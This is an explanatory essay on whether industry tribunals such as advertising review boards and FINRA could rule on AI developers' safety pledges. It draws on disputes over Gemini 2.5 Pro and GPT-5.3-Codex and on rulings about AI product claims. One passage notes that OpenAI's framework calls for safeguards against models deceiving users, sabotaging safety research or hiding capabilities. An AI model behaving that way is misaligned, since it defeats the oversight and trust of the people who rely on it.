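# Industry tribunals as models for judging AI safety pledges

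## What is an industry tribunal, and what would one judge in AI?

An industry tribunal, or self-regulatory tribunal, is a body that an industry sets up or funds to decide whether a particular firm or person broke the industry's code, its written rules of conduct. These tribunals hear complaints about misleading advertisements, inaccurate newspaper stories, the marketing of prescription medicines, lax anti-doping programmes and dishonest stockbrokers. Some get their authority only from their members' consent, while others act under a statute and can end a person's career.

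No industry body has yet ruled in this way on a promise about AI safety. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 they have made many safety pledges, which are public promises about testing, safeguards, security or disclosure that no law required at the time. When a critic says that a developer has broken a pledge, the developer usually decides what the pledge meant.

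### Three kinds of pledge

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. Nine more companies signed over the following year. One fairly concrete term in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits companies to publishing a report on every significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations they ran, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" are within scope.

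Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", since the company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That argument fits the scope clause reasonably well, whether or not OpenAI had the clause in mind. But when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the point of comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. A judge would first have to decide which version bound OpenAI, and nobody had that job. Associated Press reporters noted on the day the pledges were announced that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight without any detail on who would audit them or hold them accountable (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023).

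Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tried to grade the results in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found that the commitments as written gave no "decidable criteria" for saying whether a company had done enough, so they turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

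A zero, though, meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public document. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might guard its weights well without disclosing how. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as compliance. A tribunal could ask the company for evidence that it had complied.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured the next set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from 16 companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model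 or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them.

The company sets the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below it. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Signatories need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking that a company keeps to its framework, so a company could satisfy that term by explaining that no outsiders do.

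Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments. In March 2025, Google released the model to the public as a "preview" without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), accusing Google DeepMind of failing to honour the commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

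Each side had some support for its position. The signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations, and Google had let anyone use a model for three weeks without publishing its model card. But the Seoul text contains no deadline for reporting and no rule on whether a preview counts as deployment. The lawmakers seem to have noticed the missing definition, because according to Nolan they asked Google to define deployment in future as the point when the public gains access.

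The British government, which had helped to broker the pledge, did not decide the point either. In July 2025, ministers were asked in a written parliamentary question what assessment they had made of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed a framework Google had recently published, but she did not say whether Google had complied (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

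That framework belongs to the last kind of pledge. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the special safeguards its own safety framework required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's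 wording "ambiguous" and the watchdog's reading wrong. OpenAI said that the safeguards applied only where high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that the model had not shown that ability.

OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, which its internal experts had confirmed. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company should clarify an unclear rule before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

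OpenAI may have been right. Its reading is possible, and the evidence on autonomy was hard for outsiders to weigh. The case is useful because the same company wrote the sentence, called it ambiguous, published the clarification alongside the model and ran the tests that put the model within the permitted limits.

Developers can also change their frameworks. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee covering new model releases. The company's stated reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the Seoul text, signatories' approaches "may evolve" as long as they give their reasons publicly. Anyone judging compliance with a framework would have to establish which version was in force at the time, and might have to decide whether withdrawing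 a promise can itself be a breach.

### The parts of a tribunal

A complete tribunal has eight parts, and for most of them the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what AI lacks.

- A code. In AI this could be one shared text, as at Seoul, or each developer's own framework. With separate frameworks the tribunal would hold every company to a different standard, and a company that had promised little would have little to fear.
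- Members bound to the code, by contract, by a condition of membership or by law.
- A route for complaints, with a rule on standing, the right to bring a complaint that the tribunal must consider. The Midas Project could go to the press and the authorities, but no industry body had a duty to hear it.
- A panel to decide the case, made up of people other than those whose conduct is in question. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which helped to confirm the finding on autonomy, is part of OpenAI.
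- A reasoned decision, setting out the facts, the panel's reading of the code and why the conduct did or did not break it. A published ruling on the words of the framework would have told other developers how a panel was likely to read similar words in theirs.
- A sanction, which is the consequence the tribunal imposes: a published finding, a correction, a charge, a fine, suspension or expulsion.
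- An appeal, to a different panel or another body.
- A public backstop, meaning a government body or law that can act when a firm ignores the ruling.

Real tribunals have these in very different strengths, and some do without the backstop altogether.

### Judging, and what resembles it

The same dispute shows how judging differs from setting standards, testing and auditing. A standard-setter would rewrite the disputed sentence to make clear to every developer whether high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards in future, but would not decide whether OpenAI had complied in February. A tester would measure how long the model can work unaided. An auditor would check OpenAI's records to see which safeguards were running on launch day, often on a fixed schedule and without a complaint, and would report the result. A tribunal applies the sentence as it stood at launch, hears the accuser and the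 company, decides whether the company broke it, and imposes a consequence if so. It may well need the tester's measurements and the auditor's report as evidence.

One organisation can do several of these jobs. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and disciplines the ones that break the rules. But setting standards and accrediting auditors does not make a body a tribunal. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the three developers were planning a body that would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors. Stan had found no account yet of any enforcement powers.

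Arbitration of a private contract is closer to judging, because an arbitrator also hears two sides and makes a decision that binds them. But the arbitrator's authority comes from the parties to the contract. Only they can start a case, and the outcome often stays confidential. Developers made their safety pledges to governments and the public, and the Midas Project has no contract with OpenAI to enforce. Sport is harder to classify. It sends disputes over anti-doping compliance to an arbitration court, but the code at issue governs a whole sector, so in that respect the court acts as an industry tribunal.

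### Three degrees of legal backing

A ruling's value depends largely on what happens to a firm that ignores it. The tribunals with the weakest enforcement rest on agreement alone. Firms are free to join and leave, so expulsion, which looks like the heaviest sanction, may give a defiant member what it wants. These tribunals rely mostly on publicity to get firms to comply.

When a tribunal relies on agreement and a public backstop, membership is still voluntary, but if a firm refuses to take part or comply, its case may go to a regulator. The regulator generally applies its own law, not the industry's code. The threat is therefore strong where the law and the code overlap, as they do on misleading advertisements, and weak where the code is stricter than the law.

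An industry tribunal is strongest when a statute makes membership compulsory. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) in this sense is a private body that writes and enforces its industry's rules under a statute and a government supervisor. One example is FINRA, which the industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe this arrangement in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* because it has become a model for AI proposals. Thomas explains that a brokerage firm has nowhere else to register, so a permanent bar from FINRA ends its ability to trade. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to the federal courts.

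| Body | What it deals with | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|
| National Advertising Division (US) | Advertising claims | Agreement, with the Federal Trade Commission as backstop |
| Advertising Standards Authority (UK) | Advertisements | Agreement, with consumer-protection and broadcasting regulators as backstop |
| Press Complaints Commission (UK, closed 2014) | Newspapers and magazines | Agreement alone |
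| Independent Press Standards Organisation (UK) | Newspapers and magazines | Agreement alone, in the form of contracts with publishers |
| Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (UK) | Drug companies' promotion | Agreement, with the medicines regulator as backstop |
| World Anti-Doping Agency and Court of Arbitration for Sport | Sports bodies' enforcement of anti-doping rules | Agreement, with national courts that enforce arbitration awards as backstop |
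| FINRA (US) | Stockbrokers and their firms | Statute with compulsory membership |
| Frontier Model Forum | Shared safety work among AI developers; no rulings on members | Agreement alone |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Safety standards for frontier models | Agreement alone, on the plan reported in September 2026 |

The two AI bodies are among the weakest. Thomas points out that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was not a member in April 2026. The founders of the planned authority also intend to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

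Governments have meanwhile begun to back developers' safety pledges with law, but without a tribunal to hear complaints first. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required major developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and by August ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted three states with framework statutes. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore end in a fine. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the Midas Project and OpenAI had no panel to rule on their disagreement about one sentence.

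## How do advertising review bodies rule on a company's claims?

Advertising review panels have settled disputes over companies' claims for more than fifty years. They compare what a company told the public with the evidence it holds, and they cannot impose fines.

The US advertising industry created the National Advertising Division (NAD) and its appeal body, the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), in 1971. The non-profit BBB National Programs now runs both. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* traces them to a decade of growing criticism from the consumer movement, and its page on NAD adds that there had been calls for government regulation, so the motive was at least partly defensive.

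NAD reviews national advertising, which includes claims on a company's own website. It judges whether claims are true and accurate, and does not review matters of taste or political advertising. It can decline a complaint, for example when the claim is already before a court or is "of such technical character that NAD could not conduct a meaningful analysis".

### The American procedure

A challenger, usually a competitor, chooses one of three tracks. BBB National Programs sets out the rules for each in *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), and the case counts below come from its *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). The National Advertising Division (NAD) also closed 24 compliance cases in 2025, for a total of 143.

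| Track | Suited to | Advertiser's first response | NAD's decision | Closed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Track SWIFT | One simple issue | Within 10 business days | Within 20 business days of the start | 26 |
| Standard | Most disputes | Within 15 business days | Within 20 business days of the last document or meeting | 87 |
| Complex | Expert reports, technical evidence or many claims | On a schedule set for the case | Within 30 business days of the last document or meeting | 6 |

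On the standard track, the challenger has 10 business days to reply to the advertiser's response, and the advertiser then has 10 more to give a final response. NAD may then meet with each side within 15 business days, before it starts writing its decision. If everyone uses all their time, a case takes 70 business days, or about 14 weeks.

The advertiser carries the burden of proof, so the challenger does not have to prove the claim false. A company must have evidence for a factual claim, called substantiation, before making it, and must supply that evidence in its first response to a challenge. NAD asks whether the company had a reasonable basis for what the advertisement said and implied. A challenger at NAD can make the company produce its evidence or face the consequences of refusing, whereas the Midas Project, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, had to argue from documents that OpenAI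 had chosen to publish.

An advertiser can submit trade secrets as evidence to the National Advertising Division (NAD) without showing them to the challenger, provided it gives the challenger a comprehensive summary of the data, including as much as it can about the methods and results. But NAD ignores any data from the challenger that the advertiser has not seen.

NAD's written decision summarises both sides' positions and explains its reasoning. If the claim fails, NAD recommends that the advertiser modify or discontinue it. NAD does not find that anyone broke the law, and a company's decision to change its advertising is not an admission of wrongdoing.

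On the standard and complex tracks, a company that loses has five business days to submit an "Advertiser's Statement", which NAD publishes with the decision. The company must begin the statement by saying whether it will comply or appeal. It may then add up to half a double-spaced page of comment, but may not reargue the case.

An advertiser can always appeal a decision by the National Advertising Division (NAD) to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB). A challenger needs permission from NARB's chair and cannot appeal fast-track decisions at all. The chair appoints panels from a pool of 93 members for 2026, according to BBB National Programs (2026). A standard panel has three people from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one member of the public, and at least three of the five must agree. Panelists may not work for a direct competitor of the advertiser. The panel considers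 the question afresh, without deferring to NAD, but accepts no new evidence.

Panels usually agree with NAD. The case list in the 2025 annual report shows six decisions upheld, one upheld in part and one overturned, although the report's summary table lists all eight as upheld.

Participation is voluntary. If a company refuses to take part or to follow the decision, NAD refers the case to a government agency, normally the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising. NAD also announces the referral in a press release and may report the advertisement to the platform that carried it. In 2025, 12 of the 143 closed cases ended in a referral.

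BBB National Programs tells advertisers that the FTC gives priority to cases the organization refers, and that a referred advertiser can expect a call from an FTC attorney. The FTC may still decide not to act.

### An ordinary American case

Procter & Gamble, which sells Crest toothpaste, challenged a smaller company, Essor, over advertising for its Boka brand. Boka toothpaste contains the mineral nano-hydroxyapatite instead of fluoride. Essor advertised that the toothpaste "remineralizes enamel" and whitens teeth, and that prebiotics in its mouthwash freshen breath.

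BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Essor Group Discontinue Certain Claims* (2025) reports the first decision, announced on 1 May. NAD accepted that the toothpaste contained the mineral. But none of Essor's remineralization studies used Boka toothpaste, and NAD found that none of the products used in them was a suitable substitute. The mouthwash claim failed for a similar reason, because Essor had studies of the prebiotic ingredient but not of the mouthwash itself. NAD recommended that Essor drop all three claims.

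Essor appealed, and in July a National Advertising Review Board panel agreed with the National Advertising Division. Essor said it "strongly disagrees", citing decades of peer-reviewed research, but would comply (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Essor Group Discontinue Remineralization, Whitening, and Mouthwash* (2025)).

After a company promises to comply, NAD or NARB can ask it to report what it has changed, either on the review body's own initiative or because someone else has raised doubts. The annual report lists a compliance case on Boka later in 2025 but does not give the result.

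### The British procedure

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the British advertising industry set up in 1962, deals largely with complaints from the public. The industry writes the rules through two committees that include trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and media owners. The Committee of Advertising Practice is responsible for the code on non-broadcast advertising, including companies' own websites and social media, and a sister committee is responsible for the code on television and radio advertising. The British rule on substantiation resembles the American one. Before an advertisement appears, the company must hold documentary evidence for any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective.

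Advertisers pay for the system through a levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space and airtime, with a rate of 0.2% for some direct mail. Agencies generally add the levy to their clients' bills. Separate finance boards collect the money so that the ASA does not know which companies have paid.

Staff at the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) settle many minor cases informally if the advertiser agrees to change or withdraw the advertisement. In a formal investigation, they ask the company for its evidence, draft a recommendation and invite both sides to comment. The ASA Council then decides whether the advertisement broke the code, by majority vote if its members disagree. About two-thirds of its members come from outside the advertising industry. The ASA publishes the ruling with its reasons and the company's name.

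Either side then has 21 days to ask for a review by the Independent Reviewer, who is not on the staff or the Council. The request must be based on new evidence or a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process. The Reviewer can ask the Council to reconsider but cannot replace its ruling, so this is a weaker check than an appeal to NARB.

Ryanair's claim to be Europe's "lowest emissions airline" went through the ordinary process at the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The airline made the claim on television, on radio and in newspapers in September 2019, and people complained that it was misleading. Ryanair sent the ASA figures on its emissions and a chart comparing airlines. In its ruling of February 2020, the ASA objected that the chart dated from 2011 and left out some well-known airlines. It concluded that Ryanair had not substantiated the claim. It told the airline not to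 run the advertisements again in the same form and to hold adequate evidence for future environmental claims.

If a company ignores a ruling, the Committee of Advertising Practice can alert media owners, who may then refuse to sell the company advertising space. The Committee can also require some advertisers to submit their material for checking before publication, and its members can withdraw trading privileges such as bulk-mail discounts. A company doesn't need a media owner to publish claims on its own website, so for those claims the ASA names persistent offenders on its site, buys search advertisements that warn consumers about them, and asks search engines to remove their paid links.

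Two sets of public authorities back up these measures. Broadcasters' licences require them to follow the ASA's rulings, and the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a broadcaster or revoke its licence. For misleading advertising outside broadcasting, the ASA can refer a company to Trading Standards, the local and national officials who enforce consumer law. In 2018 it referred the ticket resale site Viagogo, which had kept advertising prices without the compulsory fees. Viagogo changed its site within a few months, and the ASA withdrew the referral.

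### Why companies obey

Companies obey partly because of the threat of referral, since the law on misleading advertisements overlaps closely with the industry's own rules. That threat grew in Britain in April 2025, when the Competition and Markets Authority gained the power to fine companies, without first going to court, up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

Complying also requires little of the company, which changes some wording but pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) presents NAD as a way for competitors to settle disputes without more costly litigation.

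Large advertisers have another reason to comply with decisions: they want to be able to use the tribunal themselves. Procter & Gamble won its case against Boka in 2025. That same year, the oral-care company GuruNanda challenged Procter & Gamble's Crest products four times, and the National Advertising Division (NAD) found the claims fully substantiated in three of those cases. A company that is so often on both sides would be worse off if its rivals stopped taking decisions seriously. Oral Essentials, another oral-care competitor, strongly disagreed with a decision against its mouthwash but said it would comply "as a supporter of the advertising industry's system of voluntary self-regulation" (BBB National Programs). Such statements are partly public relations, but they are consistent with the companies' incentives.

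This last reason probably matters little to a company that expects to appear only once, or that gains more from the disputed claim than from the forum.

### Funding, delay and weak penalties

Critics of self-regulation object first to how it is funded. The ASA depends on a levy on the businesses it judges. NAD charges competitors to file challenges, and its parent's corporate partners pay less to file. Advertisers' employees also form the majority on a standard NARB panel. In response, the bodies point to safeguards. Britain has an arm's-length levy and a mostly lay Council, and in America direct competitors cannot sit on panels. NAD also opens about a fifth of its cases itself, and in 2025 these included cases against Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so it is evidently willing to take on large companies. Finding out whether it treats its parent's partners more gently would require comparing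 their results with those of other advertisers.

Delay is a more practical problem, because a campaign may last only a few weeks. HSBC's posters about its climate finance appeared in October 2021, and the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled them misleading a year later. By then, an instruction not to repeat an advertisement has little effect on the company. The ASA has responded by using software to scan large numbers of online advertisements, so that it can act without waiting for a complaint.

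American advertisers complained about NAD's pace. Reed Smith (2020), a law firm, reported that a standard case could take four or five times as long as the four weeks planned for the new fast track. In response, BBB National Programs' *After Seven Months, the Verdict is in* (2020) reported that fast-track cases took ten business days on average. But the fast track accepts only single-issue cases with uncomplicated evidence, so a dispute over whether a technical test supports a claim would normally have to go through the standard process.

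Companies can also avoid a ruling by withdrawing a claim. Essor permanently dropped several other Boka claims during the case, so NAD did not decide whether Essor could support them and treated them as if it had recommended their removal. This gets doubtful claims off the market sooner, but the public doesn't learn whether the company could support them.

The best recent evidence for the complaint about weak penalties comes from the American mobile-phone market, which three large companies dominate. In 2025 Verizon challenged T-Mobile's claim that families could save 20% by switching. T-Mobile lost at the National Advertising Division, appealed to the National Advertising Review Board, lost the main points again and promised to comply. Verizon objected that the revised advertisements conveyed the same message, and in October the Board recommended further changes, which T-Mobile accepted.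 T-Mobile then advertised that customers could "save up to 20%", with a new disclaimer.

In January 2026 NARB concluded that T-Mobile had made no "bona fide attempt" to comply with its panel's recommendations (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026)). NARB had already decided to refer the company to the FTC when T-Mobile announced that it would ask NAD to reopen the case and consider new evidence. T-Mobile maintained throughout that it had acted in good faith and made substantial changes.

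Verizon took T-Mobile's next campaign, "Save Over $1,000", straight to court, and a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 (Tushnet, 2026, *Court enjoins T-Mobile’s “Save over $1000” campaign for comparing apples to oranges*). The judge calculated that a fair comparison would show a saving of $228.84 a year. The injunction bound T-Mobile immediately, whereas NARB had only been able to review claims and make recommendations.

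The main penalty NAD itself can impose is publicity, and it bars the parties from adding their own. Companies that take part agree not to issue press releases about decisions or use them in advertising, a rule meant to keep the process from becoming a marketing weapon. In October 2025 AT&T launched a commercial calling T-Mobile the company "most challenged for deceptive ads" and issued a press release saying NAD had asked T-Mobile 16 times to correct its claims. NAD demanded that AT&T withdraw both. AT&T sued and, according to Telecompetitor, asked the court to declare that NAD's procedures were unenforceable against it.

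While the suit was pending, T-Mobile refused to take part in a new case AT&T had brought over its 5G network. NAD announced it would refer T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025)). T-Mobile said it had "serious confidentiality concerns" about handing over information in a case AT&T had started (MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*).

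A week later, NAD backed down and conceded that the commercial had not broken its rules, because AT&T had relied on published information. T-Mobile, which had itself just refused to take part, called the reversal "bad news for industry self-regulation". AT&T dropped its lawsuit the next day, so no judge decided whether NAD's procedures bind the companies that use them.

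## Can advertising review test what AI companies say about safety?

Advertising review bodies can test a claim about AI safety if it is factual, specific and part of an effort to sell something. But no published ruling from the National Advertising Division (NAD), its appeal board (NARB) or Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) appears to concern catastrophic risk or whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Their AI rulings so far deal with whether features were available, how well they worked and what advertisements implied about them.

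### Apple, Microsoft and Google

When Apple released the iPhone 16 in September 2024, its website described Apple Intelligence, a package of AI features, as "Available Now", but none of the features was available at launch. The National Advertising Division (NAD) opened a case on its own initiative, and its decision, *Apple Intelligence* (2025), sets out the timeline. The first features arrived in late October, several more in December and another at the end of March 2025. A promised upgrade to the voice assistant Siri had not appeared when NAD ruled that April.

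Apple sent NAD support pages, press releases and demonstrations of the features. It also pointed to a footnote leading to small print that said some features would arrive "in the coming months". NAD found that the small print contradicted the headline and that Apple had lacked support for its claims when it first made them. Most of the features had arrived by the time of the ruling, but this did not change NAD's decision. Apple said it disagreed but would follow the recommendations.

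The decision itself cost Apple little. The advertising lawyer Gonzalo Mon reports in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* that Apple also faced eight class actions on the same issue, which were later combined into one. In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal judge to approve a $250 million settlement.

In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) also examined Microsoft's claims for Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. Microsoft's website stated that 67% of users "say they are more productive" over six weeks, 70% over ten weeks and 75% over more than ten weeks. Its evidence was a survey of 885 users, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. NAD accepted that these users felt more productive. But it considered the claim, with its exact percentages and periods, to be objective despite the word "say", and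 did not accept the survey as support for it. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose the basis for it.

Microsoft did better on claims that left out Copilot's length limits. Copilot could summarise documents of up to about 80,000 words and rewrite documents of up to about 3,000, but the advertising did not mention these limits. Microsoft produced internal records showing that very few users ran into such limits, and NAD did not ask it to change those claims. Microsoft had withdrawn five other numerical claims, including one that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster, so NAD never decided whether they were accurate. The company disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to comply.

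The survey ruling is relevant to safety testing because many safety tests measure a stand-in for a risk, not the risk itself. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on proxy tests of long-range autonomy. NAD requires test results to be "a good fit" for the claim. It prefers industry-standard tests, though it has accepted companies' own tests for new technologies under certain conditions. A panel could therefore judge whether a proxy test supported an advertised claim without deciding how autonomous the model was.

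An earlier case concerned a video Google released in December 2023 to launch its Gemini model. The video seemed to show the model responding in real time to speech and live images, but Google had used still images and text prompts and had shortened the answers. According to Mon, NAD suggested that a brief on-screen note about shortened sequences was not enough, and Google unlisted the video. Google, Microsoft and Apple had all signed the White House commitments on AI safety, but NAD's cases against them were about product features.

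### Claims that a product keeps people safe

The ruling closest to a safety claim concerned a baby monitor. Horizon Brands advertised that its "AI-Powered" monitor could detect crying, laughing and movement, and told parents it would help ensure their child's safety so they could "rest easy". The National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026) reports that the company's internal tests showed about 89% accuracy for laughs and 78% for cries. The monitor also worked only at certain distances and with the infant in the frame.

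In December 2025 NAD accepted that the product used AI, since it contained an AI chip, but told Horizon to stop using the safety language and to disclose the limits on motion detection prominently (BBB National Programs, 2025). Horizon agreed to comply. Mon explains that parents could reasonably have thought the technology itself provided safety, when it only gave them information to act on. Similarly, an AI company's statement that "we test our models for dangerous capabilities" does not establish that "our models are safe".

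NAD found adequate evidence for the AI claims about a second baby product, a bassinet sold by Dorel. The company claimed that its AI could translate a baby's cries into categories such as hungry, sleepy or gassy. Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance On Substantiating AI Claims* (2026) describes NAD's review of the data used to train the model, tests of the model on new data, and proof that it worked in the product on sale. Dorel's system distinguished cries with about 92% accuracy and remained as accurate after the company built it into the bassinet.

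Another company, Kami Vision, sold a camera that it said used AI to detect falls "with very high accuracy" and alert carers. BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* reports that the company dropped the claims during the inquiry, so NAD did not rule on them.

NAD opened all of its 2025 AI cases itself, not in response to rivals' complaints, according to the National Law Review. Apple, Microsoft and Horizon agreed to comply, so their cases did not go to NARB.

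One ASA case came closer to a dispute about an AI product's safeguards, though the ASA did not test them. In January 2026 a YouTube advertisement for PixVideo, an AI video app, showed a woman's clothing being erased to reveal bare skin. Eight people complained. The company replied that its terms banned nude images and that automated systems blocked them, but conceded that the advertisement suggested otherwise. The ASA said it understood that the app did not permit such images, but it upheld the complaints because the advertisement implied that the app could undress people and treated doing so without consent as acceptable. The company had already withdrawn the advertisement.

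The ASA could not rule on whether PixVideo's blocking system worked. Its *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains that the ASA's code covers advertisements, not the products in them, so the ASA "cannot comment on the (in)actions of the AI product itself". The ASA can still demand evidence for an objective claim about what a product does. In October 2023, for example, it upheld a complaint against the app maker Codeway for exaggeration, according to HSF Kramer's *AI washing*.

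### Federal Trade Commission cases

Unlike NAD, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue binding orders and obtain money from companies. In a 2026 FTC case, Cox Media Group and two marketing firms had sold small businesses an "AI-powered" service that they said could target advertisements by listening to conversations near smart devices. According to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026), the FTC alleged that the firms were merely reselling email lists from data brokers and that the people on the lists had never opted in. The three companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. The orders prohibit them from misrepresenting the features of their marketing services.

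NAD's decisions on Apple and Microsoft both cite the FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had promoted its online legal service as a "robot lawyer". In December 2025, Simpson Thacher reports, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could generate customer reviews. The FTC's complaint against Rytr had been about what people might do with the tool. The Cox case is a better comparison for a false safety claim because it was about what the sellers said their product was. The DoNotPay, Rytr and Cox cases did not concern catastrophic risk.

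### Which statements a panel can review

A panel won't ask for proof of puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that nobody would take it as fact. The ASA gives the example of a car insurer that said its insurance "really solves your problems". "We care deeply about safety" would probably be puffery too. "Our safest model yet" is harder to classify because it sounds like a slogan, but the developer's own test results could contradict it. NAD did not treat "rest easy" as just a slogan when the product was a baby monitor.

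The statement must also be advertising. NAD defines advertising broadly, including paid messages meant to persuade people of "the value or usefulness of a company, product or service". In the Microsoft case, NAD reviewed technical support pages because they were part of a website that sold Copilot licences. Microsoft argued that its business customers would learn about any limits from its sales staff during a sales process of about nine months. NAD answered that a sales process cannot correct a misleading public claim that draws customers in.

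Promises about the future are harder to test than statements about the present. During NAD's inquiry, Apple labelled the delayed Siri functions as "in development" and due in a future update. NAD found that this adequately described their status, but it did not rule on whether Apple would deliver them. Courts can make a similar distinction, as in a lawsuit described by Simpson Thacher that failed because the alleged misrepresentations "were not false at the time of purchase".

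But a promise can imply a claim about the present, which a panel can test. In its Microsoft decision, NAD cited a 2023 case against the meat company JBS, which had advertised that it would reach net zero emissions by 2040. NAD had recommended that JBS drop the claim because the company could not show that it was already carrying out a plan likely to meet that goal. If a developer advertised that it would never release a model above a certain level of risk, a panel could likewise ask whether the developer had defined that level and had a way to measure it, though the panel could not establish that the developer would keep the promise.

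These distinctions put the main kinds of AI safety statement in different places:

- A system card is much the same kind of document as the model card in the Gemini dispute. It consists largely of factual statements about the past and present, which suit this kind of review. The doubt is whether it counts as advertising. A developer would say that it writes system cards to inform researchers and governments. NAD could reply that the card is on a website that sells the model, as Microsoft's support pages were. The case for review would be strongest if a sales page quoted the card.
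- A safety framework consists mostly of conditional promises, and its main purpose is not to sell anything. A panel would probably decline to review it directly. If a product page stated that a model "meets our safety framework", however, that would be a claim about the present. A panel would then have to read the framework to decide whether the claim was true, and might face the same ambiguity that divided OpenAI and the Midas Project.
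- A chief executive's post could fall on either side. If it announces a new model and says that the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, it is promoting a product with a measurable claim. A prediction that the company will solve AI safety within five years is an opinion about the future, and a post about government policy probably isn't advertising at all.

### An invented example

Suppose an invented developer, Norwell AI, sells access to a model through a product page that says the model "was independently tested for biological misuse before release". If a rival challenged this statement at NAD, NAD could review it because it is a factual claim about past testing and appears on a page that sells the product.

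Norwell would have to support each part of the sentence. Its evidence would probably need to include:

- its contract with the tester, showing who paid, who chose the tests and whether Norwell could change or suppress the results;
- the tester's report, with its methods, dates and findings;
- an explanation of how the tests measured misuse, since a good score on a biology exam does not show whether a model would help someone to make a pathogen more dangerous;
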